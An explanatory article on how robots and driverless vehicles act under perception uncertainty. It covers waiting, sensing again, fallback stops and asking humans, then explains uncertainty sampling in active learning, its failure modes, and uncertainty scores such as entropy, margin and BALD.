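# What a robot should do when its perception is uncertain: waiting, looking again, stopping safely or asking a human, and the idea of uncertainty sampling

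## The choices open to a robot that is unsure what it sees

Robots and driverless cars act on the output of perception software, which turns camera images, radar echoes and laser measurements into statements about the world such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". Some of these statements are wrong. Others are right but based on little evidence, because the light is poor, a parked van blocks half the view, or the object looks unlike anything in the images used to train the software. If the machine can also estimate how far to trust each statement, it can do more than act on a statement or ignore it. It can wait, look again, move to a safe state or ask a person.

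For example, a small delivery vehicle with nobody aboard might be driving down a residential street at 36 km/h (10 metres a second) when its camera detects something pale and low in its lane, 30 metres ahead. The object may be a plastic bag or a small child crouching. At its current speed, the vehicle will reach it in three seconds.

### From the camera to the brakes

The image goes first to a detector, which finds objects and passes each one to a classifier. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, here perhaps bag, child, cyclist, car and "other". Most classifiers give each class a score, and the scores add up to 1. For one object, they might be 0.70 for bag, 0.25 for child and 0.05 for the rest combined. The object's position can also be uncertain. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes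 a scheme in which each object comes with a class probability and a bounding box, which marks where the object is and has its own confidence interval.

In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) describe the usual driverless software as four components: perception, prediction (where each object will go next), planning (what path and speed to take) and control (steering and brakes). If perception passes on only its most likely label, "bag", the planner never receives the 0.25 probability that the object is a child, and the vehicle may drive over it. A sensible driver would brake, since braking for a bag delays the trip by a few seconds and hitting a child may kill them. In *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2015) make this point about a robot that must either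 stop or go: the right action depends on the probability of each class and on how bad each mistake would be, so the more likely label can be the wrong one to act on. The prediction component also needs the 0.25, because a child who runs moves differently from a bag drifting with the wind.

In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) want every component to accept probabilities from the one before it and pass probabilities on. In their example, an oncoming car is about to turn across the vehicle's path, but the perception system misses both its indicator and its position in the turning lane. If the system passes on only a hard label, meaning its single best guess, the planner has no reason to slow down. Probabilities would still give the planner some chance of a turn, enough to make it drive cautiously, even if perception made the same mistake.

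Shah and colleagues compared two prediction programs that are nearly identical except that only one receives class probabilities. On data that included those probabilities, the program that used them predicted the paths of other road users more accurately over three seconds. The best of its five guesses was off by 0.63 metres on average, against 0.72 for the other program. Over eight seconds the gap (5.00 against 5.62 metres) was small compared with the margin of error, and simply assuming that every object keeps its present velocity gave an error of 5.17 metres. Shah and colleagues also report that the better-informed program led to better driving in complex simulated scenarios, but the simulator's data contained no class probabilities, so that result is harder to attribute to them. The benefit therefore looks real but modest. They write that most driverless vehicles still operate without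 capturing this kind of uncertainty.

Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, point out that perception often reports objects that are not there, and that planners which treat all reports alike drive overcautiously. Their planner weighs alternative manoeuvres by probability, so it reacts gently to an object that probably does not exist but can still avoid a collision if the object turns out to be real.

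A fatal crash shows what can go wrong when a robot relies on a series of bare labels. On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's output. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds the label alternated between "other" and vehicle several times, then changed to bicycle, to "other" and to bicycle again, but never to "pedestrian". At each change the software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it mostly predicted that the object would stay where it was. It did not place her fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

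A planner with class probabilities might have braked in time, but that is a guess. The clearer fault is that the software lost the object's history when its label changed, even though something had been moving sideways across the road for several seconds. Uber later changed the software to keep that history.

### Five things the vehicle can do

The delivery vehicle can carry on with its normal plan as if the most likely label were right. This needs no extra time, stopping place or helper. It can do harm only if the label is wrong and the object is not a bag.

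The robot can wait, delaying its decision while the same sensors take more readings. In that time the object may blow away or stand up. But waiting uses up time and distance. Gentle braking, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 25 metres to stop a vehicle from this speed, so the robot can wait only half a second before it is too late to stop gently. Hard braking, at 6 metres per second squared, takes a little over 8 metres, which leaves about two seconds to decide, minus any delay from the computer and brakes.

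The vehicle can gather more data by acting to see better, rather than just waiting. It might shift within its lane to change the angle, or turn a second sensor on the object. This also takes time, and the manoeuvre must be safe whether the object is a bag or a child.

The robot can take a fallback action, which engineers have prepared for when it cannot trust its normal plan. For a vehicle, this is usually some kind of stop. The delivery vehicle pulls in to the kerb and halts, which makes the parcel late and may block the street. It also needs a safe place to stop, which is available on a quiet road but may not be in a tunnel.

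The robot can also ask a human, by sending a picture to someone who replies "bag", "child" or simply "go round it". This requires a working connection, a person who is free and able to help, and enough time for that person to look. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), which deals with robots exploring difficult ground, treats the operator's expertise and whether help would improve progress as hidden quantities that the robot has to estimate before it raises an alert. The robot may also have to choose between asking and looking again. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a robot planning a route past doubtful obstacles assigns one penalty to asking the operator and another to checking an obstacle itself.

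A robot can combine these options. When a vehicle slows down, its camera has time to get closer to the object and a person may have time to answer. The options can also fail together, as they did in Tempe. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, but it took up most of the 1.2 seconds left before impact. The software gave no alert when the pause began, and the operator was looking down towards her phone, so she did not know she was needed. The design also ruled out maximum braking if it could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The alert and a gradual slowdown began 0.2 seconds before impact, and the vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

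### Asking to learn and asking to act

Two kinds of research speak of a machine that asks when it is unsure, and they mean different things by it.

In active learning, a training algorithm selects examples for people to label so that the model will perform better later. The best-known rule for doing this, uncertainty sampling, comes from *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). Lewis and Gale wanted to sort news stories but could not label them all, so they used the classifier's uncertainty to choose which ones a person should label. These labels were for training, and no story needed an immediate decision. Lewis and Gale assigned stories to their final categories with a separate rule based on how serious each type of mistake would be.

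Roboticists first used the method in much the same way. Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues (2013), in *Driven Learning for Driving*, used uncertainty sampling to build a map of traffic lights from video of central Paris. Their program processed the images in batches, ranked them by how uncertain the classifier was, and asked a human about the top few. It limited the number of questions to avoid annoying the person, then retrained the classifier with the answers. All of this happened offline, so an answer the next morning would have worked just as well.

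A robot in operation asks a human for help because it must act now. Chernova and Veloso applied uncertainty sampling to this situation in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014). Their robot learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation, from a human teacher's demonstrations. It acts by itself when the classifier behind the policy has high confidence, and requests a demonstration when confidence is low. The demonstration shows the robot what to do now and also becomes training data, so that the robot will be more confident in similar situations and ask less often.

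A person's answer can both guide the delivery vehicle and help train its classifier, but one rule can't pick the questions for both purposes. Suppose the classifier is split evenly between a plastic bag and a small heap of leaves. A label would be useful for training, but the vehicle can drive over either, so it would gain nothing by asking on the road. Now suppose the classifier gives 0.95 to bag and 0.05 to child. Uncertainty sampling would give this case low priority because the classifier is fairly confident, but the vehicle should still slow down. If a question goes unanswered in training, the learner can move on to the next example, whereas a vehicle on the road is still moving and needs something safe to do in the meantime.

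*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a system for robot arms that chooses among three responses. It acts when one candidate action clearly fits the instruction. When several fit, it asks a question, such as whether the user meant the left or the right. When none of the movements the robot can produce would do the job, it asks a person to intervene physically and trains on the correction. Answering a question takes a person much less effort than intervening, so requesting the wrong kind of help wastes human effort.

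### The question in AI safety

AI safety researchers came to the same choices from a more general worry about what a learned system will do in situations unlike those in its training, a difference called distribution shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which lists research problems for the field, has a section on it. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals on an office floor or, if it had never seen a pet, try to wash one with soap. The paper stresses the danger that the system may perform badly while remaining confident.

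Most of that section is about detecting an unfamiliar input. One short passage contains three suggestions for what the machine should do next, each with a difficulty.

The robot could ask a human, but it may be unclear what to ask when its output has many interdependent parts. "Is that a child?" is easy to ask about a single object, but there is no such obvious question when the robot doubts its whole map of a cluttered room. In an emergency, there may also be no time to ask.

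The robot could act conservatively. Methods for this existed in 2016, including reachability analysis, which can keep a machine in states from which a known cautious policy can still bring it to safety. Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that had combined such methods with a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

A robot could also gather information that clarifies what it perceives, as a person in a noisy room moves closer to the speaker. It could go further and try a risky chemical reaction in a controlled setting, or seek out practice with accented speech. Learning agents of the time did little of this, perhaps because their test environments were too simple to require it.

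Some researchers rule out questions on the road altogether because time is short. In an interview with Davey (2018), *How AI Handles Uncertainty*, the computer scientist Brian Ziebart describes systems that seek more information when they are uncertain, but the article makes an exception for self-driving cars. A car that spots a strange object ahead should slow down, watch how other cars respond and steer round it if that is safe. This seems right for the three seconds on the residential street, but the case against asking is much weaker once the vehicle has stopped, because it can then usually wait for an answer.

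Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has since built a whole agenda on the distinction that the 2016 passage drew in a few lines. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, asks two questions: how to detect distribution shift or uncertainty, and how to behave once the machine has detected it. The case for needing the second rests on a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop. One day there is a vase on it. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three, so no amount of cleverness with those data will settle the matter. The robot has to get the information from somewhere else. Plaut's answer is that it should ask for help and act cautiously until help arrives, "by simply doing nothing" or by following a fallback policy. (A moving vehicle cannot do nothing in this sense, which is why its fallback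 needs designing.)

Constant human supervision would also protect the vase, but it becomes impractical as the number of machines grows, and people may react too slowly to check every action. If machines ask for help when they need it, the same number of people can supervise more of them. Plaut concedes that even this fails when there are too many machines per person, and responds partly by arguing that nobody should deploy machines in high-stakes uses unless people can at least partly supervise them. Commercial pressure may override this, so the agenda also covers how machines can act cautiously without a helper.

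Plaut's own experiments suggest that progress on one question does not bring progress on the other. In one, Plaut and colleagues told AI agents built on language models that they could quit a risky task, and listed the conditions under which they must. Without any new detector, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The test could not separate the effect of quitting from that of a prompt that mentions safety. The results for detection were worse. In a video game called CoinRun, an agent had learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They let the agent hand over to a mentor whenever a measure of doubt crossed a threshold, but several of the more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random at the start of a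 level. One of the two best rules ignored the screen and asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that had gone a long time without finding the coin would eventually ask.

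## Uncertainty sampling, the rule of asking about the least certain case

In the CoinRun experiments, asking at random was hard to beat. Researchers also use random choice as the standard for judging uncertainty sampling, since it takes no effort to set up and gives a sample that resembles the data as a whole. Lewis and Gale, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, started from the problem that random sampling fails on rare classes of text, and many useful classes are rare. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class and there is money for 500 labels, a random sample has about a 61% chance of containing no members, and no program can learn to recognise the class from such a sample.

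Search engines already had an alternative, relevance feedback, in which people label the texts that the current classifier rates most likely to belong. This suits a search, because the user wants to see those texts anyway. Lewis and Gale call the same method relevance sampling when it is used to train a classifier. It works less well as the classifier improves, because the top-rated texts are then nearly all members, often near copies of one another, and labeling them teaches the classifier little. Theorists had also studied learners that make up their own examples for a teacher to label, but programs of that time would probably have produced gibberish, so the problem was still how to choose well among existing texts.

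### How the loop works

The method needs a pool of unlabelled examples, a person willing to label some of them, and a classifier that gives a probability along with each answer. It then repeats five steps:

1. Train a first classifier on a few labelled examples.
2. Use it to score every unlabelled example, which gives each one a probability of belonging to the class.
3. Pick the examples with probabilities nearest 0.5.
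4. Have the person label those.
5. Train a new classifier on all the labels so far, and go back to step 2.

With two classes, uncertainty is greatest when each has a probability of 0.5. With more classes, there are several ways to measure uncertainty, such as entropy or the margin, the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Margin sampling, which appears often in later tests, picks the examples with the smallest margin.

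Ideally the person labels one example per round, so that each answer can influence the next question. Larger batches make sense when scoring the whole pool is slow. Lewis and Gale thought the hardest requirement was for the classifier to rank examples sensibly by uncertainty after training on only a handful of labels.

For each word in a text, their classifier took the logarithm of the ratio between how often the word occurs in members and how often it occurs in non-members, then added up the results to get a total S. It computed the probability of membership as 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bS)), with a and b fitted to the labelled examples. Adding up the words treats them as independent, which they are not ("savings" and "bonds" tend to appear together), so S on its own gives exaggerated probabilities, which b can correct by scaling S down.

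They also changed step 3 to take the two texts nearest 0.5 from above and the two nearest from below, instead of the four nearest overall. News agencies send out the same headline many times, and identical headlines get identical scores. If ten copies of one headline all score 0.502, the plain rule could fill the whole batch with them, while the two-sided rule fills at most half. There was also some earlier evidence that pairs of examples from opposite sides of the boundary make good training data.

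### The newswire experiment

Lewis and Gale tested the method on headlines that the Associated Press sent out between 1988 and early 1993. They used 319,463 for training and 51,991 for testing, and defined ten rare categories with between 208 and 1,560 training headlines each. A headline belonged to a category if the agency's keyword for the story contained a certain string of letters. As a result, the "bonds" category included headlines about savings bonds, but also about the activist Julian Bond and an ornithologist named James Bond.

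Each run began with three headlines from the category. The program then added four labelled headlines in each of 249 rounds, for a total of 999. It looked up the labels in the agency's data instead of asking a person. Each category had ten runs, each with a different starting three. Relevance sampling followed the same procedure. For random sampling, the experimenters also started with three headlines from the category, then added random headlines in steps up to the full training set.

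The table gives average F scores for eight of the ten categories. An F score combines precision P (the share of headlines the classifier put into the category that belong there) with recall R (the share of the category's headlines that it found), as 2PR / (P + R). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Category | 10 labels (3 + 7 random) | 999 labels, relevance | 999 labels, uncertainty | All 319,463 labels |
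|---|---|---|---|---|
| nielsens | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| boxoffice | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| burma | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| ireland | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| hostages | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| quayle | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| dukakis | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| tickertalk | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Uncertainty sampling beat relevance sampling in all ten categories. Random samples of about 1,000 headlines mostly produced very poor classifiers. Random sampling usually needed 100,000 or more labels to match what uncertainty sampling achieved with fewer than 1,000, and in some cases it needed 500 times as many. The "500-fold" reduction in the paper's abstract is therefore the top of the range, and a hundredfold reduction was more typical.

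Much of the gain probably comes from the rarity of the categories. If the classifier's probabilities are roughly right, about half of the headlines that score near 0.5 are members, compared with one in several hundred or more headlines picked at random. But relevance sampling should find even more members, and it did worse, so finding members can't be the whole explanation.

Lewis and Gale were cautious about their result. In six of the ten categories, 999 chosen labels gave a better classifier than all 319,463, so the program was making poor use of the extra labels. They suspected the step that selects which words to use, which kept several thousand words when it ran on the full set. This matters for the 500-fold figure because the large random samples in that comparison suffered from the same fault.

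No method worked on the "tickertalk" category, not even training on the full set. Results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of at least 10% of the average score in several categories. When the three starting headlines were not typical of their category, the first classifier was poor and took a long time to find more members.

Those three headlines also took no labelling effort to find. Someone labelling at random would need to read about 3,000 headlines to find three in a category that covers one headline in 1,000. The paper suggests starting with a keyword search or a list of likely words, but that only helps if the person already knows what headlines in the category look like.

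The paper does not settle when to stop labeling. A sample chosen for its difficulty reveals little about how well the classifier does on ordinary cases, so measuring that requires labeling a second, random sample, which has to be large if the class is rare.

### Query by committee

The theory behind the method was two years older. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training several classifiers on the same labels, then asking about the example on which they disagree most. Seung and colleagues analysed this procedure for two toy problems. The easier one is the high-low game, in which the learner must find a hidden threshold on a line, and each label reveals whether a point lies above or below it.

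If the learner could always ask about the midpoint of the remaining gap, ten answers would narrow the threshold to about a thousandth of the line. Ten random points leave a gap of about a sixth of the line on average, because most of them land where the answer is already known. The committee comes close to the midpoint strategy without computing the midpoint. Its members are thresholds drawn at random from the remaining gap, so any point on which two of them disagree lies inside the gap, and labelling that point always shrinks the gap. The error then falls exponentially with the number of questions, whereas Seung and colleagues note that it falls only as an inverse power with random examples.

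Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992), in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, extended the result to many more kinds of classifier, provided that each question yields at least some fixed amount of information on average. The number of questions the learner asks grows only with the logarithm of the number of unlabelled examples it looks at, yet its error is nearly as low as if it had asked about all of them.

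Lewis and Gale called this result provocative and listed its assumptions: the labels contain no noise, some classifier of the chosen type gets every example right, and the learner can draw classifiers at random from all those that fit the labels so far. None of these assumptions holds for news stories. In the high-low game, for example, one wrong answer permanently rules out the part of the line that contains the true threshold. So Lewis and Gale replaced the committee with a single classifier and used its own probability to measure doubt. They knew that a single classifier tends to understate the uncertainty and may be unrepresentative.

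### Mistakes that the learner never asks about

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, showed that such a classifier can lead to sampling bias. As the learner picks its questions, its training set looks less and less like the data it will meet later. The learner can then get stuck with a bad answer even if it has unlimited labels.

Their example, which has four groups of points on a line, can be restated for the delivery vehicle. Suppose the vehicle has to learn one number, the height above which it must avoid an object. Of the objects its camera records, 45% lie almost flat on the road and are harmless. Another 5% are bricks and bits of metal, which are slightly taller and dangerous. The next 5% are taller again, and the shorter half of these are plastic bags and the taller half are small dogs. The remaining 45% are people, bicycles and cars.

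Training starts with ten random labels. About one time in three, all ten come from the two big groups. When that happens, the program sets its threshold roughly halfway between flat things and tall things, among the bags and dogs. The least certain objects are the ones nearest the threshold, so every question from then on is about a bag or a dog, and the threshold settles at the height that separates them. The program never asks about a brick, because bricks lie well below the threshold and it classifies them as harmless with high confidence.

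It ends up misclassifying 5% of objects, all of them bricks that it would drive into. A threshold just below the bricks would misclassify only 2.5%, and those mistakes would be needless stops for bags. With random sampling, about one in twenty labelled objects would have been a brick. An appendix to *k-Volume* (2026) outlines a related failure, in which the boundary is misplaced and the rule selects points for labelling that the classifier already gets right.

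Dasgupta and Hsu's remedy is to group the data by similarity before requesting any labels, label a few random members of each group, and request fewer labels from a group once all its labels match. They tried this on 43,500 records in seven classes, the rarest of which made up 0.014% of the records. Random sampling needed more than 8,000 labels to find at least one example of every class, while their method needed 880. But plain margin sampling also beat random sampling in their tests on handwritten digits and newsgroup posts, so the trap is possible but not usual.

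Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, later explained why the same rule can do better than training on all the data in one run and get stuck in the next. Finding the classifier with the fewest mistakes is too hard to compute directly, so training programs minimise a smoother penalty instead. That penalty counts every example, and a few extreme ones far from the boundary can pull the boundary away from the position with the fewest mistakes. Mussmann and Liang proved that when the labels come from near the boundary, each new one on average moves the classifier in the direction that lowers a smoothed version of the error rate itself. Intuitively, a small shift of the boundary changes the answers only for examples close to it, and their labels show which way to shift it.

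Uncertainty sampling therefore moves toward a lower error rate, but the error rate can have several local minima, and the starting labels decide which one the learner reaches. In an artificial problem with four clusters, Mussmann and Liang started from two labels and ended with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on which two they used. Ordinary training gave about 20%. They then made 2,860 runs on 22 real datasets, continuing each until no useful questions remained. On most of the datasets, uncertainty sampling ended with a somewhat higher average error than training on everything, though some runs ended lower. Larger random starting sets reduced both the average error and the spread of errors. They cite the six categories from 1994 as an early case of a small sample beating the full set, so their account is a second possible explanation for that result, besides faulty word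 selection.

### Questions with no useful answer

An example can also be uncertain because nobody could determine the right answer, or because the model cannot learn what it would need to know. Asking about such examples wastes labels.

Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found this on a large scale in visual question answering, where a program answers written questions about photographs. They tested eight methods of choosing examples, several of them forms of uncertainty sampling, with five models and four datasets. Hardly any combination did better than random choice, and some did worse. Neither larger starting sets nor methods that deliberately pick varied examples changed this.

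To find out why, they tracked a model's confidence in the right answer on each example during training. In one of the main datasets, that confidence started low and stayed low for 25% to 30% of the examples. These examples were whole families of questions rather than scattered labelling errors. Some required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?") or outside knowledge, and others had several right answers ("What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds many things). The models remained unsure about such questions no matter how many they saw, so uncertainty sampling kept choosing them and selected learnable examples only when few of these questions were left.

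When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly such examples, the same methods needed only a third to a half as many labels as random sampling. Removing a quarter of the pool helped less, and a tenth less still. This is good evidence that those examples were the cause, but it is not a remedy, because the researchers used the labels of the entire pool to decide what to remove. One of the main datasets also left little room for improvement, since training on all of the data instead of half raised accuracy by only 2%. Current models can read text in photographs, so the groups of examples that models can't learn would be different today.

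A vehicle's recordings contain many images that uncertainty sampling could select, such as a shape behind a wet windscreen or a few grey pixels at the far end of the street. The person labelling the image may not know what it shows either. If the labelling form has no "can't tell" option, that person's guess goes into the training data as though it were a fact.

### How many labels the rule saves

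The saving varies widely between datasets, even with the same algorithm, and on some datasets uncertainty sampling does worse than random choice. To find out why, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, measured how many times more labels random sampling needs than uncertainty sampling to reach the same error, using logistic regression (a standard simple classifier) on 21 datasets. The saving was largest where the final classifier made few mistakes. When it was wrong less than 10% of the time, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third of the labels that random sampling did. The correlation between the saving and the inverse of the error rate was 0.79.

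They also derived the relationship. For this type of classifier, the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. At the boundary p is 0.5, so the product is 0.25, its highest possible value. For a random example it is usually much smaller. If the probabilities are right, the chance of a mistake on an example is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is that chance multiplied by the larger of the two, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Averaged over all examples, a random label therefore carries between Err/2 and Err, where Err is the final error rate. Dividing 0.25 by these gives the saving:

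1/(4 Err) < saving < 1/(2 Err)

Random sampling needs 5 to 10 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling when the final error is 5%, and 1 to 2 times as many when it is 25%. The proof of these ranges covers a simplified version of the algorithm in the limit of many labels, and the upper bound also requires fairly symmetrical data.

The formula fits the two extreme results in this section surprisingly well, though this is only a rough check because neither case meets the conditions of the proof. In a category with one headline in 1,000, even a classifier that always answers "no" is wrong only 0.1% of the time, and at that error rate the formula gives a 250- to 500-fold saving. In visual question answering, a quarter or more of the examples were unlearnable, so the final error stays high and the predicted saving is close to nothing. Mussmann and Liang point to earlier tests with neural networks,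 which found a sixfold saving on handwritten digits (1% error), a twofold saving on photographs in ten classes (10%) and no saving on photographs in a hundred classes (35%).

This is fairly encouraging for a robot. A mature perception system is right about nearly all the objects it sees, so most randomly chosen labels would only confirm what it already gets right.

A theorem in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025) offers weaker support than it seems to. It gives an upper limit on the learner's remaining uncertainty and shows that this limit falls faster when the learner chooses its own examples than when it samples at random. But a learner can be certain and still make mistakes, as the program that never asked about bricks did.

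### Results from 2025 and 2026

In recent tests, uncertainty sampling has mostly shown a modest advantage over random sampling. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested both with logistic regression on three two-class tasks, starting with 20 labels and adding up to 100 more. Over the whole course of learning, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the two classes) was 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points higher with uncertainty sampling. On a breast cancer dataset, the lead peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.3 points by 400. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) includes a comparison in which final accuracy was 63.4% with margin sampling and 61.9% with random sampling.

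Some applications do much better. In *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026), a model that predicts a property of light-controlling materials needed 935 labelled examples on average to match the accuracy that random sampling reached with 2,500. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) also reports faster learning and a better final model, using sensor data from structures.

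The old rule remains useful despite more elaborate measures of doubt. *probly* (2026) compared many methods that try to separate epistemic uncertainty (from the model's lack of knowledge, which suitable data would reduce) from aleatoric uncertainty (from noise or ambiguity that more data would not remove). In principle, a learner should choose its questions using only epistemic uncertainty. On tables of measurements, though, no method beat an ordinary model with margin sampling, and most did not beat an ordinary model given labels for randomly chosen cases. Scores that combined both kinds of uncertainty worked better than epistemic scores alone.

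This seems to clash with the lesson about unanswerable questions, but *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) helps to reconcile the two. On a set of plankton images, choosing examples purely for their true ambiguity gave a learning score of 0.800, compared with 0.872 for random sampling and 0.887 for margin sampling. Ambiguity alone is a bad guide, but examples near the boundary between two classes tend to be both somewhat ambiguous and informative, and a score that ignores ambiguity altogether may miss them.

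Earlier comparisons of selection methods often contradict one another, and Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*. They ran about 4.6 million combinations of dataset, starting labels, batch size, model and selection method, which took some 3.6 million hours of processor time. They then drew small random subsets of the results to imitate studies of ordinary size. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the methods could rank in almost any order. The ranking became reliable from about 4,000 combinations, which is more than many published comparisons include.

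They also found that results from the same method could differ more between two software packages than results from two different methods in the same package. Whether uncertainty sampling appears to work may therefore depend as much on the code as on the rule. Changing the starting labels made little difference to the overall ranking of methods, but that ranking may not hold for a team that labels one dataset once, from a single set of starting labels.

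*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) lists three conditions in which methods of this kind often fail to beat random choice: very few initial labels, large batches, and distribution shift. Robots can face all three. A fleet that sends its recordings for labelling once a month works in large batches, and a move to a new city is a distribution shift.

The number of labels needed before uncertainty sampling is useful depends on the model. In Uy's tests the advantage was greatest when labels were scarce, but those models took at most 30 numbers as input, and 20 labels were enough to place a rough boundary. A neural network that works on images may have no meaningful boundary at that stage, so its uncertainty is not a useful guide to which examples to label. Methods that first choose examples from across the whole range of the data work better in this phase. *Active Learning for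 Cascaded Object Detection* (2026) describes the two approaches as complementary, and *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) combines them by weighting coverage of the data by uncertainty, so that it can work with few or many labels.

Annotators are also more likely to mislabel hard cases. Uy simulated this with up to 30% of labels wrong overall. On the breast cancer data, these mistakes cut the advantage of uncertainty sampling by about one percentage point more than random mistakes did, at most of the noise levels. The other two datasets showed no such effect. Uncertainty sampling still had an advantage on all three datasets when averaged over the course of learning.

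The most worrying result in that paper for a safety system is that uncertainty sampling can improve balanced accuracy while making a classifier detect less at a low false alarm rate. One of Uy's datasets comes from a telescope that must distinguish gamma rays from background events. With 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 points. But when the classifier had to keep false alarms to 10% of background events, its detection rate for gamma rays was 9.2 percentage points lower than that of a classifier trained on randomly chosen examples. At a limit of 5%, it was 8.3 points lower.

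This result comes from one dataset and one simple type of classifier, but the mathematics in Mussmann and Liang suggests a reason for it. Labels from near the boundary locate it well but give little information about how fast the probability rises or falls on either side. The delivery vehicle relies on that information when it slows down for a 0.05 chance of a child, which is far from the 0.5 line where the training labels would cluster. Choosing labels this way could raise overall accuracy while making the vehicle worse at deciding when to brake.

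## Measuring doubt, and when the measure is wrong

The delivery vehicle's planner can use class probabilities directly to set a speed. The vehicle also has to decide whether to rely on an output. Engineers often reduce the probabilities to a single uncertainty score for this decision. The score should rise as the output becomes more likely to be wrong.

### Scores from a single output

Three scores are in common use. If p₁ is the highest class probability and p₂ the second highest, they are:

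- Least confidence: 1 − p₁
- Margin: p₁ − p₂ (a small margin means high uncertainty)
- Entropy: −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, added up over all the classes

Entropy is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely. For three classes, the maximum is 1.58 bits.

With two classes, the three scores always rank examples in the same order, with 0.5 as the most uncertain case. With three classes they can disagree. Suppose the vehicle's classifier distinguishes only bags, leaves and children, and gives these outputs for two objects:

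| Bag, leaves, child | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.23 bits |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 bits |

The entropy in the top row is 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.15 + 0.05 × 4.32, and in the bottom row it is 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2. Least confidence gives both rows the same score. The top row is more uncertain by margin, because bag and leaves have almost equal probabilities, while the bottom row is more uncertain by entropy, because the probability is more spread out. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes the same difference, with margin responding mainly to confusion between two classes and entropy to confusion among all of them.

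None of the three scores depends on what the classes are. If "leaves" and "child" changed places in the top row, the chance of a child would go from 5% to 45% and every score would stay the same. Merging classes that call for the same action before computing the scores partly fixes this. The vehicle can drive over bags and leaves, so the two outputs become 0.95 against 0.05 and 0.75 against 0.25. All three scores now show more doubt about the second object, which is also more likely to be a child. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar approach in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of ways to catch perception errors while a machine is running. In their example, a classifier that cannot tell a car from a truck could report "vehicle".

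### Disagreement among several models

A classifier may assign the label "child" a probability of 0.5 because the picture is too blurred for anyone to tell, or because its training data included hardly any objects like this one. The output is the same in both cases, but engineers can try to distinguish them by training an ensemble, a set of classifiers that differ in their random starting weights or in the data they learn from. The members tend to agree on familiar inputs, but their answers can differ widely on unfamiliar ones because nothing in their training made them agree.

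Query by committee already used such disagreement to choose questions. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a way to measure it, which they called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD:

BALD = entropy of the average output − average entropy of the individual outputs

The entropy of the average output measures the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual outputs is the part that would remain even if we knew which model was right, so it estimates the aleatoric uncertainty. The difference estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Here are two cases with two models each:

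| Probability of a child, by model | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The average output is 0.5 in both rows, so a score based on that average is the same for both. BALD is zero when both models are unsure and high when each is confident of a different answer.

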